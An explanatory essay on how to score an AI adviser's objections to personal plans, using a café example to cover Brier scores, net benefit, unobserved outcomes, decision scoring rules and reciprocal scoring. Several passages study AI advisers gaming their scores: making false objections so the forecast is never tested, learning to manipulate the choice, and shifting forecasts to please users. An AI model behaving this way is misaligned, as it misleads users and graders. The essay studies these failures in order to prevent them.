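A Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number. An adviser is well calibrated if events happen about as often as its stated probabilities imply. For example, about 70 percent of the cafés to which it gives a 70 percent chance of closure should close. Discrimination is the ability to tell plans that will fail from plans that won't.

*Calibeating* (2022) illustrates the difference with two weather forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. The first alternates between a 100 percent and a 0 percent chance of rain and is always right, while the second gives a 50 percent chance every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25.

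For example, suppose that 70 of 100 cafés close, and that careful questioning would divide the 100 into 60 weak cafés, of which 54 close, and 40 stronger ones, of which 16 close.

| Adviser's forecasts | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for every café | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% for the weak, 40% for the strong | 0 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 99% for the weak, 10% for the strong | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
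| 100% for every café | 0.09 | 0 | 0.30 |

Each Brier score equals 0.21 plus the calibration error minus the discrimination. The 0.21 is the uncertainty in the results, 0.7 × 0.3. To get the calibration error, a grader groups the cafés by forecast, squares the gap between each group's forecast and its closure rate, and averages over all the cafés. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's closure rate and the overall rate of 70 percent. Statisticians often call the calibration error "reliability" and the discrimination "resolution."

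The adviser that gives every café a 70 percent chance of closing is perfectly calibrated, and at Maya's threshold it objects to every plan. Seventy of its 100 objections come before a closure, though it needs no information about any particular café to achieve this. When most plans fail, an adviser can build a good-looking record simply by objecting to all of them.

The adviser that says 99 and 10 percent gives people with Maya's threshold the same recommendations as the one that says 90 and 40 percent. But its overconfidence would hurt someone with more to lose, who can tolerate only a 30 percent chance of closure. That person would hear "10 percent" and go ahead, when the real chance is 40 percent.

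Calibration is valuable because people have different thresholds for acting. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove that it is equivalent to a guarantee for everyone with bounded payoffs who acts on the forecasts: over the long run, none of them could have done better by consistently choosing a different action whenever the adviser gave a particular number. A calibrated number can still be uninformative, as with the forecaster who says 50 percent every day.

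AI systems have had trouble with calibration. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2025 test by Nel in which leading models were overconfident on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, and mostly did worse than just stating how often such events happen. Newer systems forecast much better, but accuracy and calibration still don't reliably go together. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four AI systems forecast 104 matches. Gemini had the smallest calibration error but the worst Brier score, while Claude had the largest calibration error but the best Brier score. With so few matches, the exact order could easily be luck.

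Brier scores are also hard to compare across different kinds of plan. If only 10 percent of people who change office jobs regret it, an adviser that gives each of them a 10 percent chance of regret scores 0.09. That is better than the café adviser's 0.15, even though the café adviser can tell weak cafés from strong ones. To address this, *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) rescaled the scores on each of its 398 questions to the same average and spread before combining them, which works only if several forecasters answer each question. MacKay doubts that tournaments with different events can be compared fairly, so advisers should be scored on the same plans.

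### Counting errors by what they cost

Maya cares about whether the forecast leads her to the better choice, not about squared gaps. Dawid and Musio show that almost any decision can be turned into a proper scoring rule. The rule takes the action that would be best if the forecast were true and scores the forecaster by the loss that results from that action. A forecaster who states its true belief is scored on the action that is best according to that belief, so it can't expect to do better by stating anything else.

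In Maya's case, a forecast above 60 percent means she keeps the job, and one below 60 means she opens the café. An adviser that believes the probability is 70 percent expects to score zero if it reports 70 and to lose 15,000 dollars if it reports 50. This rule is proper but not strictly proper, because forecasts of 61 and 99 percent lead to the same action and so to the same score. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, show that every two-way choice produces a threshold rule like this. They also argue that experimenters should tell people how they will be scored before calling their choices bad. By the same reasoning, an adviser needs Maya's figures before anyone scores its recommendation against them.

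Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that the Brier score is proportional to the average loss over every threshold from 0 to 100 percent, weighted equally. This makes it a reasonable choice when nobody knows the thresholds of the people an adviser serves, but a poor one when those thresholds all lie in one region. The logarithmic score gives extra weight to thresholds near 0 and 100 percent.

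The Brier score can rank a less useful test above a more useful one. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, imagine patients of whom 20 percent have a cancer that has spread, where missing the spread is far worse than operating needlessly. One test catches 95 percent of the cases but also flags half of the other patients. A second test catches only half the cases and flags 5 percent of the other patients. Doctors should prefer the first test, but the second has the better Brier score (0.14 against 0.41, where lower is better). Assuming that no patient's cancer has spread also scores better (0.20) than assuming that every patient's has (0.80). Similarly, if home-secured loans seldom go wrong but are ruinous when they do, an adviser could get a good Brier score by never objecting to them.

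Flores and colleagues accept the example but think the problem is averaging over thresholds that no sensible doctor would use, so they average only over a plausible range. For Maya, that range would be the 53 to 67 percent implied by her rough figures. This seems the better approach for advice, because people know their own values only approximately.

Assel and colleagues prefer a measure called net benefit, which uses one threshold at a time. Adapted to objections from the formula in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, it is

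net benefit = (justified objections ÷ plans) − (false alarms ÷ plans) × (threshold ÷ (1 − threshold)).

In a net benefit calculation, an objection is justified if the plan would fail and a false alarm if it would succeed, whatever the evidence supported at the time. At a threshold of 60 percent, the last factor is 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5, so a false alarm costs 1.5 times what a justified objection saves. This matches Maya's figures, since she forgoes 90,000 dollars with a false alarm and avoids losing 60,000 with a justified objection. In medicine, a missed problem is usually worse than a false alarm. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a doctor who would do a biopsy at a 10 percent risk of serious prostate cancer, and who therefore treats a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

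Suppose an adviser sees 100 plans like Maya's and objects to 40, and 28 of the objections are justified and 12 are not. Its net benefit is 0.28 − 0.12 × 1.5, or 0.10, which is as good as preventing ten closures per 100 plans with no false alarms. In money, the adviser saves its clients $1,680,000 and costs them $1,080,000, a gain of $6,000 per plan. The calculation assumes that someone sees the result of every plan, including those that people dropped because of the objection.

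Sorting objections by results lets luck affect individual entries, but over many plans, net benefit rewards the same objections as the ex ante standard does. On average, an objection to a café with a 70 percent chance of closure adds 0.7 − 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.25, one at 40 percent subtracts 0.5, and one at exactly 60 percent adds nothing.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reviews 32 measures and recommends reporting discrimination, a calibration plot and a measure such as net benefit together. This is sensible for AI advisers too, because a poor net benefit shows that the advice isn't helping, and discrimination and calibration help to show why.

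### Scoring the silences

The adviser in the example did not object to 60 of the 100 plans, and its net benefit of 0.10 is the same however those 60 turned out. But their outcomes determine whether 0.10 is good, because the obvious comparison is with an adviser that objects to everything, whose net benefit would include them.

| Failures among the 60 plans it let pass | Failures among all 100 | Its net benefit | Net benefit of objecting to everything |
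|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 40 | 0.10 | −0.50 |
| 36 | 64 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 42 | 70 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

A record of the adviser's objections alone would look the same whether 12 or 42 of the 60 plans it let pass fail. If 12 fail, the adviser is picking out the bad plans well. If 42 fail, those plans are just as risky as the ones it objected to, and its clients would have done better with an adviser that objected to every plan.

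Ignoring the plans an adviser didn't object to also overrates advisers that object only when failure is almost certain. Suppose an adviser objects to only ten of the 100 plans, all of them nearly hopeless, and nine fail. Then 90 percent of its objections were justified, compared with 70 percent for the adviser that objected to 40. But its net benefit is only 0.075, because many of the plans it didn't object to also failed.

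Silences are easy to overlook because they often happen while the person is asking about something else. If Maya asks only for a name for her café and the adviser suggests one, it has not objected to her plan. To score that silence, a grader needs a forecast. With an AI, the grader can get one by asking "How likely is this café to close within two years?" in a copy of the conversation that Maya never sees. The grader has to do this at the time, while the same model is still running.

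### How many results it takes

Suppose 70 percent of one adviser's objections are justified and 60 percent of another's. For people with Maya's figures this gap is the difference between a useful adviser and a useless one, since at 60 percent the net benefit is zero. A grader who wants to detect it can use the standard test for comparing two proportions. The usual settings allow a 5 percent chance of announcing a difference between equally good advisers (in either direction) and an 80 percent chance of detecting the real one. They enter the formula as 1.96 and 0.84, and 0.65 is the average of the two rates:

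*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 356.

The grader needs about 356 objections with known results for each adviser. If an adviser objects to 40 of every 100 plans, the grader must follow 890 plans for two years. If the gap is half as large, 70 percent against 65, the grader needs almost 1,400 objections for each adviser.

Probability forecasts carry more information than a count of hits, but it can still take hundreds of them to distinguish skill from luck. MacKay considers questions with about even odds and calculates that after 100 of them, a forecaster who is always ten points off has a 16 percent chance of beating one who knows the true probabilities. After 400, the chance is 2 percent. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that if an AI's Brier score is truly 0.02 better than the market's, detecting the difference with 80 percent power takes about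 350 resolved forecasts. Detecting a difference of 0.01 takes roughly four times as many.

Margins in real contests can also be too small to show who forecasts better. At the World Cup, the Brier scores of the four AI systems and the betting market ran from 0.469 to 0.483. That range is 0.007 on the halved scale that MacKay uses, and his rule of thumb is to trust a winner only if the margin exceeds 0.02. In the summer 2026 round of the forecasting site Metaculus's contest between professional forecasters and AI systems, the professionals finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935, meaning that equally good teams would finish at least that far apart about 93 percent of the time.

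A grader can judge advisers sooner by having two of them forecast the same plans and comparing their scores plan by plan. Bad luck such as a recession affects both advisers, so the comparison removes much of the noise. Forecasts about early results also help, because they give the grader more results per plan, but those results partly overlap with later ones. For example, a café with poor sales in its third month is also more likely to close, so counting the two as separate results would overstate the evidence.

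Using old cases saves the most time, because their outcomes are already known. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* sets its questions at a past date, gives the AI an archive of what was available then, and scores the answer at once. A grader could do this with thousands of cafés that opened five years ago. However, the model's training data may reveal how things went. It probably doesn't cover a particular small café, but it does cover the pandemic that closed so many cafés in 2020, which would give a forecast dated 2019 an unfair advantage. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* cites work by Li and colleagues which found that telling a model to forget what happened later doesn't solve the problem.

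AI systems have become very good at ordinary forecasting questions. In mid-2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, although the human forecasts dated from 2024. But the forecast inside an objection is conditional, such as "if Maya opens the café, it will probably close." Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that when the institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the best humans, and the institute is preparing a new test. A good record on elections and economic statistics is therefore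 weak evidence that an adviser is right about Maya's café. If she keeps her job, the forecast about the café can't be scored, because the café never opens.

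## When the option not taken is never observed

Most of the results a grader sees come from people who ignored an objection. These people differ from those who followed it, and collecting more results doesn't correct for the difference.

Suppose an adviser objects to 100 café plans with Maya's payoffs, and 70 of the cafés would close if they all opened. Twenty of the owners have exceptional stamina, and only 30 percent of their cafés would close, compared with 80 percent of the others. The adviser could not have identified these owners, because everyone who wants to open a café claims to work hard. All 20 open anyway, as do five of the other owners, and ten of these 25 cafés close. A second adviser objects to 100 plans, of which only 50 would fail, but the 25 owners who ignore it are mostly reckless, and 20 of their cafés close.

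| | First adviser | Second adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 75 people drop the plan (results never seen) | 60 would have closed | 30 would have closed |
| 25 people go ahead (results seen) | 10 close | 20 close |
| Closure rate in the record | 40% | 80% |
| Closure rate if all 100 had opened | 70% | 50% |

At a threshold of 60 percent, the true net benefit per objection is 0.25 for the first adviser and −0.25 for the second, so only the first adviser's objections do more good than harm. A grader who calculated net benefit from the visible results would get −0.50 for the first and 0.50 for the second, and would reach the opposite conclusion.

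Without further assumptions, the grader knows only that, of the 100 cafés the first adviser objected to, ten closed, 15 survived and 75 never opened. If all 100 had opened, anywhere from 10 to 85 percent could have closed, and a million results in the same proportions would leave that range as wide. The range narrows only if more people ignore the advice. If 90 of the 100 had gone ahead and 63 had closed, the true rate would lie between 63 and 73 percent, and the grader could conclude that the objections were sound on average.

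Approvals leave a much fuller record than objections, because people who are told their plan is good usually carry it out. A grader will therefore learn of most closures an adviser failed to warn about, but few of those it prevented.

### Why accuracy scores can reward a false objection

A proper scoring rule gives honest forecasts the best expected score when the forecast doesn't affect which result is observed. Maya's case doesn't meet this condition because she acts on the forecast. Suppose she always does what the adviser recommends, and a grader gives the adviser a Brier score for its forecast about the option she takes. The adviser believes that the café has a 50 percent chance of closing, which makes it worth opening, and that she has a 95 percent chance of still being employed in two years if she stays in her job. If it reports both numbers honestly, she opens the café and its expected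 penalty is 0.25. If it falsely objects that the café has a 70 percent chance of closing, she keeps her job, which lowers the adviser's expected penalty to about 0.05 but costs her 15,000 dollars on average.

Ignoring forecasts about options that nobody takes does not solve this. The economist Robin Hanson proposed doing so in markets where traders bet on the consequences of each option, with the organiser cancelling bets on the options not taken. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example of how this fails. A company will invest in solar or wind power, whichever the market rates as more likely to be profitable. The market rates solar's chance at two in three and wind's at two in five. The last trader agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is only one in three. If the trader reports both chances truthfully, the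 company picks wind, cancels the bets on solar and pays nothing for the correction. If the trader corrects the solar forecast but falsely claims that wind is hopeless, the company picks solar and pays for the correction, although solar is the worse investment.

Othman and Sandholm analysed this problem in 2010 for a decision maker who always takes the best-looking option. They proved that if the forecasts determine the choice without any randomness, no scoring rule can make complete honesty the adviser's only best policy (recounted in Chen and Kash, 2011, *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*). Misreporting an option that nobody will try doesn't lower the adviser's score.

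A weaker guarantee is possible. Suppose the adviser states a probability of success *p* for each option, and scores 2*p* − *p*² if the chosen option succeeds and −*p*² if it fails. An honest adviser's expected score is *p*², which is highest for the option most likely to succeed. The adviser therefore does best when the decision maker takes that option and its forecast for that option is truthful. But it can say almost anything about the rejected options without changing its score, provided they still look worse. When Maya heeds an objection, the café is the rejected option, so the rule doesn't guarantee a truthful forecast for the café, which is the forecast the grader wants to check.

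### Leaving some of the choice to chance

Chen and Kash showed that if the option is chosen at random and every option has some chance, however small, a scoring rule exists under which the adviser does best by reporting all its beliefs truthfully. Chen, Kash and colleagues construct such a rule by inverse-probability weighting, which divides any strictly proper score for the chosen option by the probability of choosing that option.

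Suppose Maya draws lots so that she follows the advice 90 percent of the time. The adviser again believes that the café has a 50 percent chance of closing. The table shows the adviser's expected Brier penalty for the café forecast, counting the penalty as zero if the café never opens.

| The adviser says | Its advice | Chance the café opens | Penalty without weighting | Penalty with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
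| 50% (its true belief) | Open | 90% | 0.225 | 0.25 |
| 70% (a false objection) | Keep the job | 10% | 0.029 | 0.29 |

Without weighting, the false objection helps the adviser because it usually prevents the test. Weighting corrects this by counting a café that opens against the advice ten times, which exactly offsets its one-in-ten chance of opening. The adviser then expects the same penalty as if Maya were certain to open, so it gains nothing by lying. Chen, Kash and colleagues compare this to an overworked teaching assistant who marks only one question per exam. Students will prepare evenly for all the questions if any of them might be marked and the rarely marked ones carry more weight.

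Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, tested the idea on simulated agents that learned from their scores how to report on two urns of coloured balls. The agents quickly learned to report accurately when the choice was random and the scores were weighted. When the better-looking urn was always chosen, they learned to manipulate the choice, although the decisions were often surprisingly good. Training can reinforce whatever raises the score, so an AI could learn to do the same without intending to deceive.

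Drawing lots to choose which objections to override also corrects the biased record. If ten of the first adviser's 100 objections are overridden this way, about seven of those ten cafés should close, and multiplying by ten gives the correct 70. Stamina no longer distorts the result because the owners did not select themselves. But the earlier comparison of two advisers required about 356 objections with known results for each adviser. With only one objection in ten overridden, it would now take about 3,560 objections for each. If an adviser is right that 70 percent of the cafés will close, the 356 owners who open against its advice will lose about 5.3 million dollars between them.

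If no lots were drawn, a grader can try to estimate how likely each kind of person was to ignore the advice. All 20 owners with stamina went ahead, so each of their six closures counts once. Only five of the other 80 went ahead, so each of their four closures counts 16 times. The estimated total is again 70 closures (6 + 4 × 16). This estimate rests mostly on four cafés, and a fifth closure among them would have raised it to 86. The grader also has to know who had stamina, but probably has no record of it, since the adviser could not have found it out.

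### Can people randomise their lives?

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) objects that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad option at random, and may not know the exact probabilities that the weighting requires. Maya could solve the second problem with a random-number generator. Whether the first applies to her depends on how close the decision is. A 10 percent chance of having to open the café costs her 300 dollars on average if the risk of closure is 62 percent, 1,500 dollars if it is 70 percent, and 5,250 dollars if it is 95 percent.

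People who are torn between two options might reasonably agree to let chance decide, and in one experiment some people let a coin toss settle a major decision. Nobody should agree to this when the adviser is warning them about a ruinous loan. Randomised choices can therefore show whether an adviser is right about close calls, but they leave its most serious objections untested.

Lowering the chance of an override makes the scheme less of a burden on Maya but makes the grader's scores less reliable. If a random draw overrides only one objection in 100, the penalty when a café survives rises from 0.49 to 49, and one lucky owner could ruin a good adviser's record. Graders could more easily randomise whether people see the objection and let them decide, but some people would then miss a sound warning.

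### Giving the adviser a share in the result

If Maya won't choose at random, a grader can score the adviser's recommendation. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies a person who always follows the recommendation and then pays the adviser according to the result. It proves that such payments can reward honesty about which option is best and its average value, but not about any other detail of its likely results. Extra rewards for predicting those details would make the adviser favour predictable options. Suppose the best option has ten equally likely outcomes and another option is certain to end badly. If the adviser is paid according to a version of the Brier score in which higher is better, it earns ten times as much by recommending the certain failure as by recommending the best option.

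The payments that do work amount to selling the adviser shares in the person's project at rising prices. If we measure Maya's results in units of 10,000 dollars above the worst case, closure is worth 0, the job 6 and a successful café 15. An adviser that says its recommended option is worth *v* gets *v* shares for a total price of *v*²/2, and each share pays whatever the option turns out to be worth. If the café has a 50 percent chance of closing, it is worth 7.5 on average, so an honest adviser that recommends it expects to make 7.5 × 7.5 − 7.5²/2, or about 28. The adviser would make 18 by recommending the job honestly, and would expect to make 25 by exaggerating the café's value to 10.

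This scheme gives the adviser good reasons to be honest, but it doesn't show whether a particular objection was correct. If Maya keeps the job, the adviser makes 18 whether the café would have thrived or failed. The scheme also requires someone to measure what Maya's life is worth to her. Hudson points out that the scheme can fail if the outcome changes what the person wants or how honestly they can report it.

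Oesterheld and Conitzer also conclude that no adviser should be able to gain when the project fails. This counts against giving an adviser credit whenever someone ignores its objection and then fails. Maya may still ask the same AI for help with her menu after she opens, and if her failure would earn it credit, it would benefit from giving her bad help.

An adviser may have its own stake in the decision. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, imagines a weather forecaster whose relative owns a banquet hall, and who exaggerates the chance of rain so that the mayor will move a ceremony indoors. He proposes compensating the forecaster for what they would lose by reporting honestly, which requires knowing how much they stand to gain. An AI whose training rewarded users' approval has a comparable reason to endorse whatever they want to do, and nobody has reliably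 measured how strong that reason is.

### Making advisers compete

Hudson removes the reward for steering by using two or more advisers. Each adviser forecasts every option, the person picks one, and each adviser's score is its accuracy on that option minus the others' average accuracy. Steering Maya towards the predictable job no longer helps an adviser, because the other advisers can predict that job just as easily.

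Suppose the café's true chance of closing is 50 percent and two advisers both know it. For each option, Maya believes the more favourable forecast. If one adviser says 70 percent and the other says 50, she opens the café, and the expected Brier penalty is 0.29 for the false forecast and 0.25 for the honest one. If both say 70 percent, she keeps the job and their scores are equal, but either adviser could then get ahead by switching to 50 percent. Hudson proves that in any stable outcome the person takes the best option and every adviser is honest about that option. In Hudson's toy experiments, training on such a competitive score improved both the forecasts and the decisions, and could remove manipulation that a model had already learned.

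The proof assumes that all the advisers know the true probabilities. Competition can correct a lie that a rival recognises, but it can't correct a mistake that every adviser shares. For example, two copies of one AI model may both wrongly believe that the café has a 70 percent chance of closing. Neither sees anything to gain by disagreeing, so neither objects, Maya keeps the job, and no one discovers the error.

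### Finding out who knows more

In *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, Babichenko (2026) asks whether an outside observer could at least find out whether the adviser or the decider is better informed. His main example is a government and an opposition whose proposals nobody tries. In every round, the decider takes one of several options and the adviser names one. The observer sees both choices but only the result of the decider's option. One party knows everything the other knows, plus enough more to improve its choices. The observer doesn't know which one, and both parties care only about being declared the better informed.

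Babichenko concentrates on scoring tests, which use a fixed formula to turn each round into a number and pick the winner from the long-run average. Such a test works when both parties choose at the same time. Results are measured as positive numbers. With two options, the decider gains the result if the choices match and loses it if they differ. With *n* options, matching is harder, so the decider loses only the result divided by *n* − 1 for a mismatch. The decider wins if the average is zero or more.

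To see why the test works, suppose Maya faces her choice every week, and closure is worth 1, the job 7 and success 16. The café is then worth 8.5 on average when the risk of closure is 50 percent, and 5.5 when it is 70 percent. If she knows the risk, she can guarantee herself an average of zero by opening 45 percent of the time when it is 50 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it is 70 percent. If she can't tell which it is, she can't open at the right rate in both cases.

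Suppose the two risks are equally common, the adviser knows which one applies each week, and Maya opens half the time. The adviser gains an average of 0.75 a week by naming the job when the risk is 50 percent and the café when it is 70 percent. No other mixture would bring Maya's average up to zero, so the test correctly picks the adviser, even though the adviser won by naming the worse option every week. A fully informed Maya also has to choose badly, because her mixture requires her to open more often when the café is the worse choice.

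Babichenko proves that, with two options, no scoring test that always identifies the better-informed party can guarantee more than half of the benefit the decider could have achieved by choosing well. Tossing a coin already guarantees half. His own matching test can do far worse. If one option is certain to yield 99 and the other 1, the decider takes the better one only 1 percent of the time.

### When one side speaks first

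Babichenko proves that no scoring test works in general when the parties choose in turn, whoever goes first. The proof uses two uncertain options. A working test would have to track which of them is better, but each round reveals the result of only one.

Maya's choice is simpler because the job has a known value and only the café is uncertain. The following test works if the adviser speaks first.

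| The adviser recommends | Maya | Her score |
|---|---|---|
| Either option | Keeps the job | 0 |
| The job | Opens the café | What she gains over the job (+90,000 or −60,000) |
| The café | Opens the café | What she loses compared with the job (−90,000 or +60,000) |

The adviser wins if the average is zero. A better-informed adviser can win by giving its best advice every time, because Maya then can't make her average positive. If Maya knows more than the adviser, she can win by opening only when she knows the advice is wrong. If a hospital contract the adviser doesn't know about has lowered the risk to 45 percent, ignoring its objection earns her 22,500 points on average. The drawback is that she also has to open cafés she expects to fail, to show that the adviser was wrong to recommend them, and keep the job when it rightly recommends a café.

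The middle row also helps interpret the record of ignored objections. The 25 people who ignored the first adviser at the start of this section gained 30,000 dollars on average, while those who ignored the second lost 30,000. The first group made better choices about their own cafés than the adviser did, and the second group made worse choices. We can't tell from either result whether the objections were right for the 75 people who heeded them.

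If Maya decides first and the adviser responds, no scoring test works, even in this simple case. When she keeps the job, the adviser may know that the café would have been better, but it can't prove it. A test that marked her down for keeping the job would wrongly penalize her in other cases. Without that penalty, an ignorant Maya could keep the job every week and never lose.

People usually tell an AI their plan before it objects. If Maya has already made up her mind, no scoring test exists for this order. If she is willing to reconsider, she makes her final choice after the advice, as in the order that does have a test, but the adviser has already learned what she thinks. Babichenko does not analyse this three-step exchange.

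He shows why an adviser can easily bluff if it hears the decision first. Suppose Maya always does what she thinks is best. An adviser that knows nothing can infer her opinion from her choice, and whenever she keeps the job, it can pretend to have inside knowledge about the café. Because the café never opens, the record looks the same as if the adviser really had that knowledge. So when the decider goes first, no reasonable test, whether or not it averages scores, can both identify the better-informed party and encourage the decider to choose well.

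### Honest parties can also look alike

The observer's task is no easier without the strategic behaviour. In another of Babichenko's examples, both parties sincerely choose what they think is best. A risky option is worth taking if its chance of success is above 50 percent. Three situations are equally common.

| What the observer sees | True chance of success if the adviser knows more | True chance of success if the decider knows more |
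|---|---|---|
| Both prefer the safe option | 0% | 40% |
| The adviser favours the risk, the decider plays safe | 80% | 40% |
| Both prefer the risk, which succeeds 80% of the time | 80% | 80% |

In the disputed cases, the adviser is right only if it knows more than the decider. The observer sees the same choices and results either way, and so could not tell who is right from any amount of data about honest parties. When the decider heeds an objection, the case belongs in the top row, where the risky plan might be hopeless or nearly worth trying.

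### What a grader can still do

Babichenko's impossibility results concern parties who face each other repeatedly, but an AI advises a million people, most of whom will open at most one café and have no interest in beating it in a test. The results also assume that the observer sees the outcome of each choice immediately, and Babichenko expects delays to make the task harder.

The half-benefit limit applies to scoring tests, which treat every round alike. A different kind of test singles out increasingly rare rounds (the 1st, 4th, 9th, 16th and so on) and rewards good results in all the others. It can identify the better-informed party almost every time, and the decider still gets nearly the full benefit in the long run. Maya can't use it because it requires an endless series of rounds in which the parties choose simultaneously.

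The tests in these theorems use only choices and results. A grader who reads the objection can also check its facts, forecast and reasoning. Babichenko also shows that a test becomes possible if both parties forecast the result of the option taken, because the better-informed party's forecasts will be closer on average. If Maya keeps her job, the adviser can forecast her pay in a year and whether she will still be working there. Accurate forecasts would show that the adviser understood the job, which is one of the two options being compared, but they would reveal little about its judgment of cafés.

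A grader can also change the order by recording the AI's view before it hears the plan. Maya describes her savings, her job and the street, and lists a café, a weekend stall and staying put without saying which she prefers. The AI forecasts each option before she tells it her plan. The adviser has to go first in this way for a test to work when one option is safe and one is risky. The AI may still guess her preference, because few people ask about opening a café unless they are considering it, but listing several serious options makes guessing harder.

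If the café never opens, the early forecast can't be checked against an outcome, but it can be compared with the AI's later forecasts. Learning that Maya is determined to go ahead might justify lowering the forecast risk by a few points, because determined owners may do better. If the forecast falls from 70 to 50 percent and she has added no other fact, the AI has probably lowered it to please her, and a grader can mark that as a fault the same day.

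## Scoring against other forecasters instead of outcomes

If Maya keeps her job, nobody will see whether the café would have closed, but other forecasters can still estimate the chance. A grader can score the adviser against their estimate instead of the missing result. Suppose the adviser states a chance of closure *q*, the reference forecast turns out to be *r*, and the penalty is the squared gap between them. The adviser doesn't know *r* in advance, so its expected penalty is

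(*q* − the average *r* it expects)² + the variance of *r*.

If the adviser can't influence the reference forecast, it scores best by stating the figure it expects the other forecasters to give. That figure is its true belief only if it expects the others, on average, to agree with it. The grader therefore has to choose a reference that honest advisers can expect to match their own beliefs.

### Predicting another group's median

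In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) recruit forecasters with strong records, split them into independent groups, and reward each forecaster for coming close to the other group's median. To use this on Maya's plan, a grader would give a group her accounts, the lease and a description of the street, but not the adviser's objection. If the group's five members put the chance of closure at 52, 60, 66, 71 and 80 percent, the median is 66, so an adviser that said 70 gets a penalty of 0.0016 and one that said 40 gets 0.0676. The median also gives the grader a probability that didn't come from the adviser. At 66 percent, the objection stands on Maya's original figures, but that figure is just inside the 53 to 67 percent range where her rough figures leave the verdict undetermined.

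The wording of a question can change the forecast. Karger and colleagues point out that governments are most likely to require masks when deaths are high, so a forecaster who thinks masks save lives might still predict more deaths "if there is a mandate". Similarly, a forecaster might take "if Maya opens the café" to imply that she has had good news first. Karger and colleagues avoid this problem by asking what would happen if the policy began immediately and nothing else changed. For Maya, the question would begin, "Suppose she signs the lease tomorrow, knowing what she knows today."

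Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes accuracy as the Schelling point of such a contest, meaning the answer people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. But other answers can be stable too. Karger and colleagues imagine three people estimating how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, who win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once they all give the same number, nobody gains by changing theirs alone. If they all know that one of them always does the serious modelling, and expect such modelling to lead everyone to the same number, only 500 million remains stable. In the café example, the low-effort answer would be the failure rate people usually quote for restaurants.

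### Does it produce accurate forecasts?

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions that would have answers within four weeks, on topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to three groups, each with five $100 prizes, and also recruited 17 superforecasters. The table shows errors in standard deviations from the lottery group's average, and lower is better.

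| Participants | Who won the prizes | Median error, best guess | Median error, full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 433 | Drawn by lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| 428 | Closest to a superforecaster panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| 423 | Closest to the outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| 17 superforecasters | Closest to the outcomes | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Scoring against the panel worked about as well as scoring against outcomes for best guesses (p = 0.40), but somewhat worse when participants also had to say how uncertain they were (p = 0.03). Participants scored either way did better than the lottery group.

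This is good evidence that people make an effort when they expect to be scored against experts, but the setting was favourable. The superforecasters were competing for accuracy prizes, so they still had a reason to predict the outcome correctly. Nobody would have that reason if the forecast were about a café that never opens. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) adds that predicting superforecasters gives people a stronger reason to be truthful than predicting a group no better than themselves, but that skilled forecasters may be better at colluding.

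In a second study, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of a dozen proven forecasters to predict each other's estimates of American COVID-19 deaths under 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams converged, and the researchers judge that the resulting recommendations hold up well in hindsight. The convergence is weak evidence of accuracy, since the teams were trying to converge.

### An adviser that is right alone

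Suppose an adviser has discovered that Maya's landlord has applied to demolish the building, which raises the chance of closure to 90 percent. The reference group doesn't know this and forecasts 50 percent. Under reciprocal scoring, the adviser's penalty is 0.16 if it reports 90 percent and zero if it copies the group. Scored against real results, the honest forecast would have an expected Brier score of 0.09 and the copied one 0.25. Reciprocal scoring therefore favors the less accurate forecast when the adviser has relevant information that the group lacks.

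Karger and colleagues answer that large teams which share information will usually find the same facts. If each of 50 people independently has a 10 percent chance of finding something, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. To address other failures, they propose choosing forecasters with well-calibrated records, having outside judges reward good written reasoning so that everyone puts in effort, and keeping team membership anonymous to prevent collusion.

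The fifty people in the reference group won't investigate one café, but an adviser normally gives reasons for an objection. If it cites a planning application, the grader can check the application and add it to the file before the group forecasts. This doesn't help an adviser that has the same facts as everyone else but weighs them better. It has no new document to show the grader, and scoring it by agreement with the group will penalize it.

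### Rewarding answers that are more common than expected

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, lets an informed minority score well. Each person answers a question and also predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer scores well if more people choose it than the group predicted.

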